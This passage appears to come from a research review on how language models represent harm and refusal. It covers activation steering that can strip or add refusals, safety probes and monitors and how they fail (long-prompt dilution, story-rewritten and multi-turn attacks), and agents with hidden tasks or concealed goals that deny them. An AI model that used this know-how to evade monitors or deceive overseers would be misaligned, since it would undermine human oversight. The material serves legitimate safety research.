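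Chat training increased the total MLP contribution in all 18 pairs of models and the attention contribution in 12. The change was specific to refusal. The MLPs pushed towards refusal words 1.1 times as strongly as towards matched sets of unrelated words before chat training, and 4.2 times as strongly afterwards. Harm did not become systematically easier to read in the same models, so chat training seems mainly to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

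Chat training may also reorganise the weights that produce harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* looked for these weights by collecting harmful answers from jailbroken models and scoring each weight W:

importance = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer)

A negative score means setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. The weights set to zero made up about 0.0005–0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

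The study tested how separable the weights were by measuring how far the harmfulness of a model's answers could fall before its accuracy on trivia questions dropped by more than five percentage points. Each reply began with the opening words of a compliant answer from a jailbroken model, a technique called prefilling. Harmfulness fell by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the base version. It fell by 96% in the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B and by 94% in the base version, but the Qwen base models already refused many requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal.

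Part of the drop could come from the edited models refusing more often. When refusal was also removed, harmfulness still fell by 82% in Llama's chat version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, it fell by only 12%, compared with 66% when refusal was left in place. Instruction training without safety training therefore produced a model whose harmful answers could be separated mainly through refusal.

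OLMo-3 7B allows a more detailed analysis because its developers released models from each stage of training. The table shows how much harmfulness fell under the same limit on lost accuracy.

| Stage of training | Refusal left in place | Refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
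| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Separation beyond refusal appears mostly at the preference stage, where the model learns to favour one answer over another. It seems to fall during reinforcement learning, but with a looser limit of ten points the last two stages score 94% and 96%, and the fall disappears. The study cannot show whether safety training causes the change, because each stage also adds other kinds of training. A fair test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the safety data.

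These results concern the ability to write harmful answers, which differs from recognising harm and from refusing. Removing the weights for writing harmful answers left recognition mostly intact in Qwen2.5 14B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the share of harmless requests labelled harmful rose from 2% to 32%. The study found a set of weights for each of four abilities (writing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it), and these sets hardly overlapped.

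### Which layers and modules carry recognition and refusal

Weng and colleagues found that attention contributed more than the MLPs to recognising harm, while the MLPs contributed more to refusal in all 18 chat models. In all 36 models, probes detected harm better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, with the largest gap in the early layers. Early attention also made harm easier to detect in the residual stream, while the MLPs added almost nothing.

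Chat training also seemed to move the refusal contribution towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the typical base model and 64% in the typical chat model. But only the chat models had received their usual closing tokens. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs identical text, the share rose in only two. In Gemma 3 12B it rose from 21% to 61%, but in Gemma 4 12B it fell from 20% to 15%. The total MLP contribution increased in all six pairs, so that increase is much better established than the shift towards later layers.

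The researchers then tested whether recognition of harm in the attention layers leads to refusal through the MLP layers. They ran Gemma 4 12B on 100 harmless prompts but replaced the output of some attention layers with their output on matched harmful prompts. The model refused 58 of the harmless prompts, up from 14 without the replacement. When the researchers also reset a few later MLP layers to their normal output, refusals fell to 16.

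This is good evidence for the pathway in Gemma, but not that it is limited to specific layers. Resetting the selected MLP layers removed 82% of the effect on refusal evidence, while resetting the same number of random later layers removed 74%. The choice of layers mattered more in Qwen3 8B, where resetting the selected layers removed 65% of the effect and resetting random ones removed 30%. In Qwen3.5 9B, resetting the selected layers removed less than a fifth of the effect, so most of it must have come through another pathway.

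The timing of refusal is clearer. In six models that can write out their reasoning before answering, harm could be read from the internal representations throughout the reasoning, although less clearly in the middle. The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak until the token just before the visible answer, where it rose sharply. The same rise occurred with reasoning turned off.

Other methods find refusal further forward in the network. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* removed refusal weights from one block of consecutive layers at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Removing them from five to seven layers around the middle was enough to match the effect of removing them from every layer.

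Lee and colleagues copied the original model's activations into one layer of the damaged model. Refusal returned abruptly once the copied layer reached a certain depth, about halfway through the network in four of the six models and later in the other two. Methods may disagree on the depth because a signal can form in the middle layers but affect the choice of words only in layers near the end.

The layer at which refusal can be restored can also change. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning, the model still lost its refusals, but copying now restored them at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15. Finding a layer where refusal can be restored therefore does not show that refusal depends on that layer alone.

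### Whether localisation increases with size

None of these four studies was designed to measure how localisation changes with model size, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly leave the effect of size as an open question. Some of the others included models of different sizes, so their results can be roughly compared across sizes.

The most direct comparison comes from Weng and colleagues, who chose a window of layers for recognition and another for refusal in eight chat models. Two families appear at two sizes:

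| Model | Recognition window | Refusal window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4 of 36 layers (11%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4 of 48 (8%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 of 60 (7%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Both windows cover a smaller share of the network in the larger model of each pair. But the windows are based on statistical cutoffs and do not measure how much of the total signal lies inside them. The researchers also had to use a different rule for the refusal window in Qwen3 14B, because its recognition window was already at the end of the network. Differences between model families are much larger than either change with size. For example, the refusal window covers 43% of the layers in Qwen2.5 7B and 16% in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

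The blocks of layers that were enough to remove refusal show a similarly weak pattern. The block was five of 32 layers (16%) in Llama 3.1 8B and seven of 64 (11%) in Qwen2.5 32B, so it had more layers in the larger model but made up a smaller share of the network. Those models also come from different families. Within the OLMo-2 family, Lee and colleagues could restore refusal 53% of the way through the network in both the 7B and the 13B model.

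Wu and Wei's last-token probe for harm worked best at a similar relative depth at every model size, so there is no sign that the best layer for reading harm shifts as models grow. In their largest models, that layer was nearly enough on its own. This could count as a form of concentration, although other layers may hold the same information.

The clearest trend with model size concerns harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that the weights behind these answers could not be separated from ordinary abilities in the 1.5B chat version of Qwen2.5. They could be separated in the 7B version, but with a significant loss of ordinary abilities, and were most separable in the 14B and 32B versions. Separation did not improve from 14B to 32B, with harmfulness falling by 96% and 94% respectively.

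These weights were few but spread out. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing only those in one continuous stretch of half the layers matched the effect of removing them all, but in the two larger Qwen models, no stretch of that length was enough.

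## Whether clearer separation makes behaviour easier to steer

Within a single model, behaviours tend to be easier to steer when the activations for examples of a behaviour and of its opposite are better separated. This does not show that larger models are easier to steer, and studies that compare model sizes disagree about how size affects steering. In one family of base models, steering had about the same effect at 6.9 billion parameters as at 410 million. In Llama 2, steering had less effect on refusal in larger models.

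### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to reverse those values. Their argument has four steps:

1. Knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, so a model has to learn both.
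2. Better alignment training sharpens the contrast between good and bad and separates it from everything else the model represents.
3. A sharper contrast gives a more exact steering vector.
4. An adversary who adds or subtracts that vector can therefore invert the model's behaviour without changing much else.

Their example is a chatbot that answers questions about Vladimir Putin. In a strongly aligned model, the activations that precede pro-Putin answers are well separated from the rest, so adding a fixed vector to a neutral activation reliably produces a pro-Putin answer. In a weakly aligned model, the two groups overlap, so adding the vector may not work.

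West and Aydin also describe two attacks that do not edit the model's activations. The first is jailbreaking. In the second, the adversary asks an aligned model to rewrite biased text as neutral text, then uses the pairs to train another model to rewrite neutral text as biased text.

The article is a perspective piece and contains no measurements. Its argument is about better alignment, whereas the dual-use claim is about model size, so the argument applies to size only if larger models represent the contrast more sharply. This is broadly true for harm, since probe error falls with size. The second step is less well supported, because pretraining already produces most of the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

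### What a fixed push does to two groups of prompts

The earlier example with two bell curves shows why separation might matter for steering. Harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 4. Suppose the model refuses whenever a prompt scores above the midpoint, 2.

Adding 4 to every harmless prompt's score raises their average from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation is 1, about 2% of these prompts still score below 2, which is two standard deviations under the new average. If the standard deviation is 2, so that d′ is also 2, about 16% still score below 2. The same arithmetic applies when an attacker subtracts 4 from the scores of harmful prompts to stop the model refusing.

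The attacker could compensate for the poorer separation with a push of 6, which brings the failures back down to 2%, but larger pushes do more damage to the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering of Qwen2.5 7B generally made the target concept more prominent, but beyond a certain strength the model wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. Good separation therefore helps both attackers and defenders by letting them use a smaller push.

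All of this assumes that the later layers use the same axis that separates the two groups, and that their decision boundary lies near the midpoint. If they use a different axis, the push can move every prompt across the midpoint without changing the model's behaviour.

There is good evidence that the assumption is too simple. When Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviours, the desired answer became less likely on roughly a third of the test questions. This could not happen in the two-curve example, because the push raises every score by the same amount.

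The later layers also respond to more than one direction. Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of finding a refusal vector in two small models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections they worked through overlapped by around 90% or more. Setting 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect. This weakens the third step of West and Aydin's argument, since a more exact vector may gain an attacker little if many rough ones work. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also points out that steering a model successfully by adding a direction does not establish that one direction reliably controls the behaviour.

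### Comparisons between concepts

Even so, greater separation does predict more effective steering on average. Braun tested 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of answers, measured the separation along it as d′, and then steered the model on 500 other questions. For behaviours with a higher d′, steering had larger effects and shifted the model in the wrong direction on fewer questions. The shift was in the wrong direction on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions for the six most steerable behaviours, compared with around half for the six least steerable.

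For the least steerable behaviours, activations with and without the behaviour overlapped heavily along the steering vector, but a trained classifier still separated them completely. This is weak evidence that the behaviours are easy to detect in the activations, because Braun trained the classifier and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 entries per activation, a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, whatever they represent.

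*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* provides better evidence. Its probes on Gemma 2 2B were more than 93% accurate on held-out examples at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In one task, completing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

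The study proposes a different predictor, linear accessibility. For each prompt, the study passes an activation from the middle of the network straight through the model's output layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the top-scoring token is the right answer. Unlike an ordinary probe, this measures whether the concept is already in a form that the output layer can use.

Across 24 simple two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia and solid or liquid, the correlation between peak accessibility and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts with no accessibility can hardly ever be steered, which explains some of this correlation. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. "Dangerous" versus "safe" was one of the concepts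 that could not be steered in Gemma 2 2B. This is little evidence about refusal, because Gemma 2 2B is a base model and the test was only whether it would complete a sentence with one of those words.

A small demonstration on refusal supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subtracting the refusal direction at the first layer, where it classified 65% of prompts correctly, did not change the model's refusals. Subtracting it at layer 13, where it classified all prompts correctly, made the model comply. Across the eight layers tested, separation and steering effect had a correlation of 0.945. However, both generally rise with depth, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

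Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the relationship more widely, on 38 datasets and six chat models from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the difference in means)² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

The correlation between this ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model, and was 0.74 across all models after controlling for either dataset or layer. The correlation was no stronger in larger models. In Qwen 3, for instance, it was 0.81 at 4B and 0.77 at 14B.

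Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from many overlapping directions, so they knew the concept's true direction. The higher the ratio, the more closely the difference in means aligned with that direction, with a correlation of 0.91. This supports West and Aydin's claim that a sharper contrast gives a more exact vector, at least when the concept is a direction. For real models, Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could produce both good separation and easy steering.

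How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting the model to behave in a certain way. Steering did slightly better for personality traits (an average score of 90.8, against 87.9 for prompting Llama) and for misaligned behaviour (71.3 against 69.4), but much worse for imitating public figures (51.4 against 88.7). Steering seems to work best on dispositions the model already has, and refusal in a chat model is one of these.

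### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, doubt that separation can make steering dependable. They cite *What Can We Actually Steer?* as evidence that separability does not consistently predict whether steering succeeds, and offer a geometric explanation.

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing along one will also change other concepts. For any one prompt, an ideal direction leads from its current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts can be split into a part along this ideal direction and a part perpendicular to it.

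The part at right angles helps if it contains more of the target concept than of the competing ones, and hinders otherwise. Which happens depends on the mix of concepts in the individual prompt. Many different mixes can produce the same ideal direction, so nobody can work out the mix from the direction alone. According to Gao and colleagues, the effect of steering is therefore predictable on average but not for any single prompt.

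The researchers tested this theory on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they shrank the part of the steering vector at right angles to the ideal direction, the concept needed stronger steering to appear, but the output stayed coherent for longer. Both results fit the theory. They then checked whether prompts with similar ideal directions needed similar amounts of steering, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.034).

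That second result is weaker support than it seems, because a noisy measure of when a concept first appears would give a correlation near zero even if the ideal direction determined the outcome. But the theory accounts for Braun's wrong-way questions, which the two-curve example cannot explain.

The two accounts partly agree. The correlations reported by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai concern averages over a whole dataset, and Gao and colleagues also expect a measurable trend at that level. The disagreement is over whether better separation would eventually make steering reliable for every prompt. This matters more to a defender, whose defence has to work on the first attempt, than to an attacker, who can try again with a different steering strength.

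### Comparisons between model sizes

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also compared five sizes of the Pythia base models on 23 of its concepts. It counts a concept as "steerable" if its accessibility exceeds 0.1, whether or not steering worked. This count rises with model size and then levels off. The last column shows the measured effect of steering, as the average increase in the probability of the target answer.

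| Model size | Average accessibility | Concepts counted as steerable | Average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The study describes the effect as growing about 3.4 times, which is correct only for the smallest and largest models. The 410M model had an effect as large as the 6.9B model's. Accessibility rose with each increase in model size, while the measured effect rose, fell and rose again. Within each model except the smallest, accessibility predicted well which concepts would steer behaviour, with a correlation of 0.68 to 0.86, but it was much less useful for predicting which models would be easier to steer.

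Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became less effective with size. They gave the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 dangerous requests with two possible replies, one refusing and one complying. They computed a refusal vector at every layer, added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. They summarised the largest change at each model size with a curve:

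y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x), where x is the number of parameters in billions

The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. It has three adjustable parameters and only three data points, so it would fit almost any decline that slows down and is no evidence for an exponential law. The data show only that the effect more than halved between 7B and 13B, then barely changed between 13B and 70B.

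Marks and Tegmark's steering results for truth in the same family were mixed. Two families of models from 2023 are not enough to settle the question, but neither provides much evidence that steering gets steadily easier with size.

### Why steering might look weaker in a larger model

Ali and colleagues' results fit poorly with their suggestion that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows the layer where it enters. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the network, which leaves roughly 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. The effect fell sharply between the 7B and 13B models, which differ by only five later layers, but hardly fell between the 13B and 70B models, even though the number of later layers doubled.

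The length of the vector is another possible cause. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the differences between refusing and complying examples, so its size relative to the activations may have differed between models. Behaviour responds to stronger steering at first and then breaks down, and a single strength might be close to ideal for the 7B model but far too weak for the 70B. A fair comparison would try many strengths on each model and compare the best results at an equal loss of fluency.

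The choice of measure could also produce a decline. Suppose steering lowers the score of the refusing answer relative to the complying one by 1 unit in each of two models. If the first model initially gives the refusing answer a probability of 0.90, steering reduces it to 0.77. If the second starts at 0.99, steering reduces it only to 0.97. The change in probability is nearly eight times larger in the less confident model. Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai, avoid this problem by measuring the difference in scores directly. If Llama 2 70B was more confident than the 7B model, some of the decline that Ali and colleagues found would come from the measure.

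The effect of steering can also differ greatly between model families, so comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another is weak evidence of how size matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions while models processed acceptable requests. Refusals rose most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma.

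Newer models that reason in writing before they answer provide a better test of whether later computation can resist steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that they had previously refused. Steering was less effective when the model kept its original reasoning, and more effective when it wrote new reasoning while being steered. Reasoning written under steering also affected the answer after the steering stopped. The written reasoning therefore carries its own signal for refusal, in addition to the one in the activations. This may offer little protection against someone who controls the model's internals, since they can steer it from the first word of its reasoning.

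### Steering towards refusal as a defence

A defender can add the refusal direction to make a model decline more requests, but adding it at a constant strength affects harmless requests too. Joad and colleagues found this trade-off at every strength they tested, although directions for safety and content policy required lower strengths than those for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

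Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though steering the second weakened the first.

Conditional steering tries to limit these costs by pushing only when a request looks harmful. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a second vector, c, which represents the condition, and compares the activation with it:

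h ← h + αr if the similarity between h and c is above a threshold; otherwise h stays the same

In effect, the method uses a detector to decide when to steer. It is very sensitive to the choice of layer and threshold, and a poor refusal vector can produce inconsistent refusals even when the detector is right.

This use of steering should benefit most from clearer representations in larger models, because its detector depends on separability. The earlier estimate for a monitor, based on Wu and Wei's error rates, gives a rough idea of the gain. If the detector may flag 1% of harmless requests, moving from a 7B to a 70B model would raise the share of harmful requests it catches from about 68% to 85% for plain wording, and from about 26% to 40% for jailbreaks. Chat models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so most of the added protection would have to come from catching jailbreaks,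 which the detector misses more often.

Steering can cause little over-refusal when the condition for refusing is easy to recognise. *Steering to Say No* (2026) steered vision-language models to refuse questions outside a chosen subject. The steered models refused few questions within that subject and did better than models that were only told to stay on it. Telling one subject from another is probably easier than telling a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

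Steering Llama 2 away from refusal worked considerably better than steering it towards refusal at all three model sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that this is because chat training had already brought the models close to the maximum amount of refusal, leaving little room for an increase. Their test used only dangerous requests, which a chat model mostly refuses anyway. Harmless requests leave much more room, and on these Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 3's refusal rate to 100% by adding the refusal direction. Steering towards refusal can therefore be very effective, but the harder task for a defender is to limit it to requests that should be refused.

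## Probes as safety monitors, and what breaks them

Probes already work as a low-compute first check on live traffic. Anthropic has tested one on a month of requests to Claude, and Google's research on probes informed the monitors it runs on Gemini. The main weakness is that a probe can fail on text unlike its training examples, such as a much longer prompt or an unfamiliar writing style. Detection is much worse in the smallest models, but it does not keep improving up to the largest.

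### From a probe to a monitor

A probe scores one activation, but a conversation can contain thousands of tokens, each with an activation at every layer. A monitor therefore needs rules for which activations to read, how to combine their scores and when to act.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, at every token of the prompt and the reply. Wu and Wei used this design, CC++, in their scaling laws. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only on the prompt.

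Scoring the reply while the model writes it allows the monitor to stop a harmful answer partway through. But a single odd token could then stop a harmless answer too, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is −3.25 and nothing happens. In use, they replace this with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

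smoothed score ← a × (new token's score) + (1 − a) × (old smoothed score)

Training is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the loss at each token t a weight that depends on its smoothed score z:

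w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ), summed over all tokens s, with τ = 1

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both exchanges. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training lowers that score.

The cutoff is usually set using harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With 100,000 harmless conversations, the cutoff would be the score that only 100 of them exceed.

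This is ten times stricter than the 1% used in the earlier estimates from Wu and Wei's error rates. Under the same bell-curve assumption, tightening the rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of plainly worded harmful requests caught in a 70B model from about 85% to 60%, and the share of jailbreaks caught from about 40% to 16%. Most flags could still be wrong. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 60 of them would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. It therefore makes sense to send flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier before refusing them.

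Kramár and colleagues chose their cutoff differently, by minimising a weighted average of errors. A false flag on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false flag on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. They accepted some mistakes on questions about hacking so that few ordinary users would be wrongly flagged.

Probes add little computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations. A linear probe on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 entries per layer, needs about 670,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 12,000 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison using smaller dimensions for the Gemma model, and also find that the probe adds practically no computation.

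### Two systems built for live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues first tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With a cutoff that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe nearly matched a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

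Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Wu and Wei found that reading every layer of their largest models gave almost no benefit, but they tested short texts of the same kind as the training data. Extra layers may matter more against deliberate attacks and at a stricter cutoff.

The probe and the Haiku classifier also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe on every exchange and sends those above a cutoff to the classifier. It then combines the two:

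final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic based on the combined score. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic the probe had flagged. The system used about one eighth as much computation as an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

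The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break it, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the earlier two-stage system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would find between one and two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions, and a large saving is useful even if robustness is only similar.

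Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, comparable to 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide.

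Both studies show that probes are useful on capable models, but neither compares models of different sizes.

### Harmful requests inside long prompts

How a probe combines token scores matters most when a prompt is very long. If harmful tokens score 10 and harmless ones score −1, a 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens has an average score of 4.5. If the same 100 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

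Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that typically contained more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code.

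| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token, for each of several scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last method, the selected probe, learns which tokens to weight within each window, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute the score, and one odd token has less influence. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

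Other changes in the input still cause missed attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Optimising directly against a probe can also lower its score, according to earlier work cited in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

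### Detecting deception by agents

A monitor for AI agents has to detect harmful behaviour by the model itself, which may happen during an ordinary task. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this purpose in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), comes from the research organisation FAR.AI and contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds.

The transcripts are labelled for knowing falsehoods, statements that contradict something the model has good evidence for. This evidence usually appears earlier in the transcript. For instance, the assistant gives a wrong answer that is marked as deceptive in the transcript, then says "yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

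The four probe designs in the comparison all read six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. The last column gives the number of trainable weights in each probe for Qwen3.5 397B.

| Probe | Tokens read | Method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last token | A linear probe for each layer, averaged | 25,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | Last token | A small neural network for each layer, averaged | 6.3 million |
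| EFC | Final question and reply | The mean of the activations and how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Final question and reply | A small transformer that compares tokens and layers | 7.3 million |

To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each of its steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They prefill the answer "No" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". The monitor uses the difference between the two scores, which cancels out the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both equally.

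The researchers tested the probes on two agent benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs the agent had only its ordinary task, and in others it was also told to pursue a hidden one. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The best text monitors, language models that read the agent's visible actions but not its private reasoning, had 97.7% and 97.6%.

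Those small differences can matter a great deal at a strict cutoff. On the BashArena runs of Qwen3.5 397B, the EFC probe caught 73% of the steps taken after the agent had started its hidden task, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%. Part of this gap may come from how Hollinsworth and colleagues handled refusals. Haiku declined to judge 0.6% of the steps, and they scored each refusal as maximum suspicion, which could use up some of the 1% false-positive allowance.

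The probes' results may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each cutoff using the same steps they used to measure false positives, while a developer would have to choose it in advance.

Probes have a clearer advantage when a lie cannot be detected from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of a 27B model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be true or false depending on the version. Probes separated true from false denials with an AUROC above 90% for five of the eight. However, the model's relative probability of admitting or denying the goal worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the axial probe.

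One of these versions pursued its goal only when told the user was a business customer. The probe detected its false denials to business customers almost perfectly (99.7% AUROC). When the model gave the same denials to users on a free plan, the AUROC fell to 75% and the probe caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent the goal as its own when talking to free-plan users. If so, a probe may miss a dangerous goal that is inactive during the test.

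### How detection changes with the monitored model's size

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on nine models from three families. On SHADE-Arena, almost every probe's AUROC was higher in the larger Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models. The share of hidden-task steps caught at a 1% false-positive rate varied less consistently with model size. The table shows this share for the EFC probe, along with each model's activation-vector length and the number of parameters it uses per token.

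| Monitored model | Total parameters | Used per token | Vector length | Steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2B | 2B | 2,048 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | 27B | 5,120 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B | 17B | 4,096 | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30B | 3B | 2,688 | 3.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120B | 12B | 4,096 | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | 8,192 | 29.1% |

Detection improves greatly from the smallest model in each family to the next one shown, then levels off. In Qwen, the levelling off may partly be because the 397B model uses fewer parameters per token and has shorter activation vectors than the 27B model. This does not explain the result in Nemotron, where Nemotron-3 Ultra exceeds Nemotron-3 Super on both measures. Whether detection levels off between those two models depends on the type of probe, since the LinearEnsemble probe caught 16% of the steps in Super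 and 46% in Ultra.

Each model also produced its own runs. A larger model may pursue the hidden task more competently or less obviously, so the table does not isolate how clearly the models represent deception.

The larger models were less sensitive to the wording of the added question. Changing the question shifted a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5 2B, but by no more than 0.06 in the versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

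Detection also improved with more training data, and on the three largest models it had not levelled off at the full training set of 152,980 transcripts. A probe trained on a smaller dataset may therefore underestimate how much information a large model contains.

### Changes of writing style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports the opposite trend with size. It trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using answers to 1,000 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. On new examples of the same kind, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

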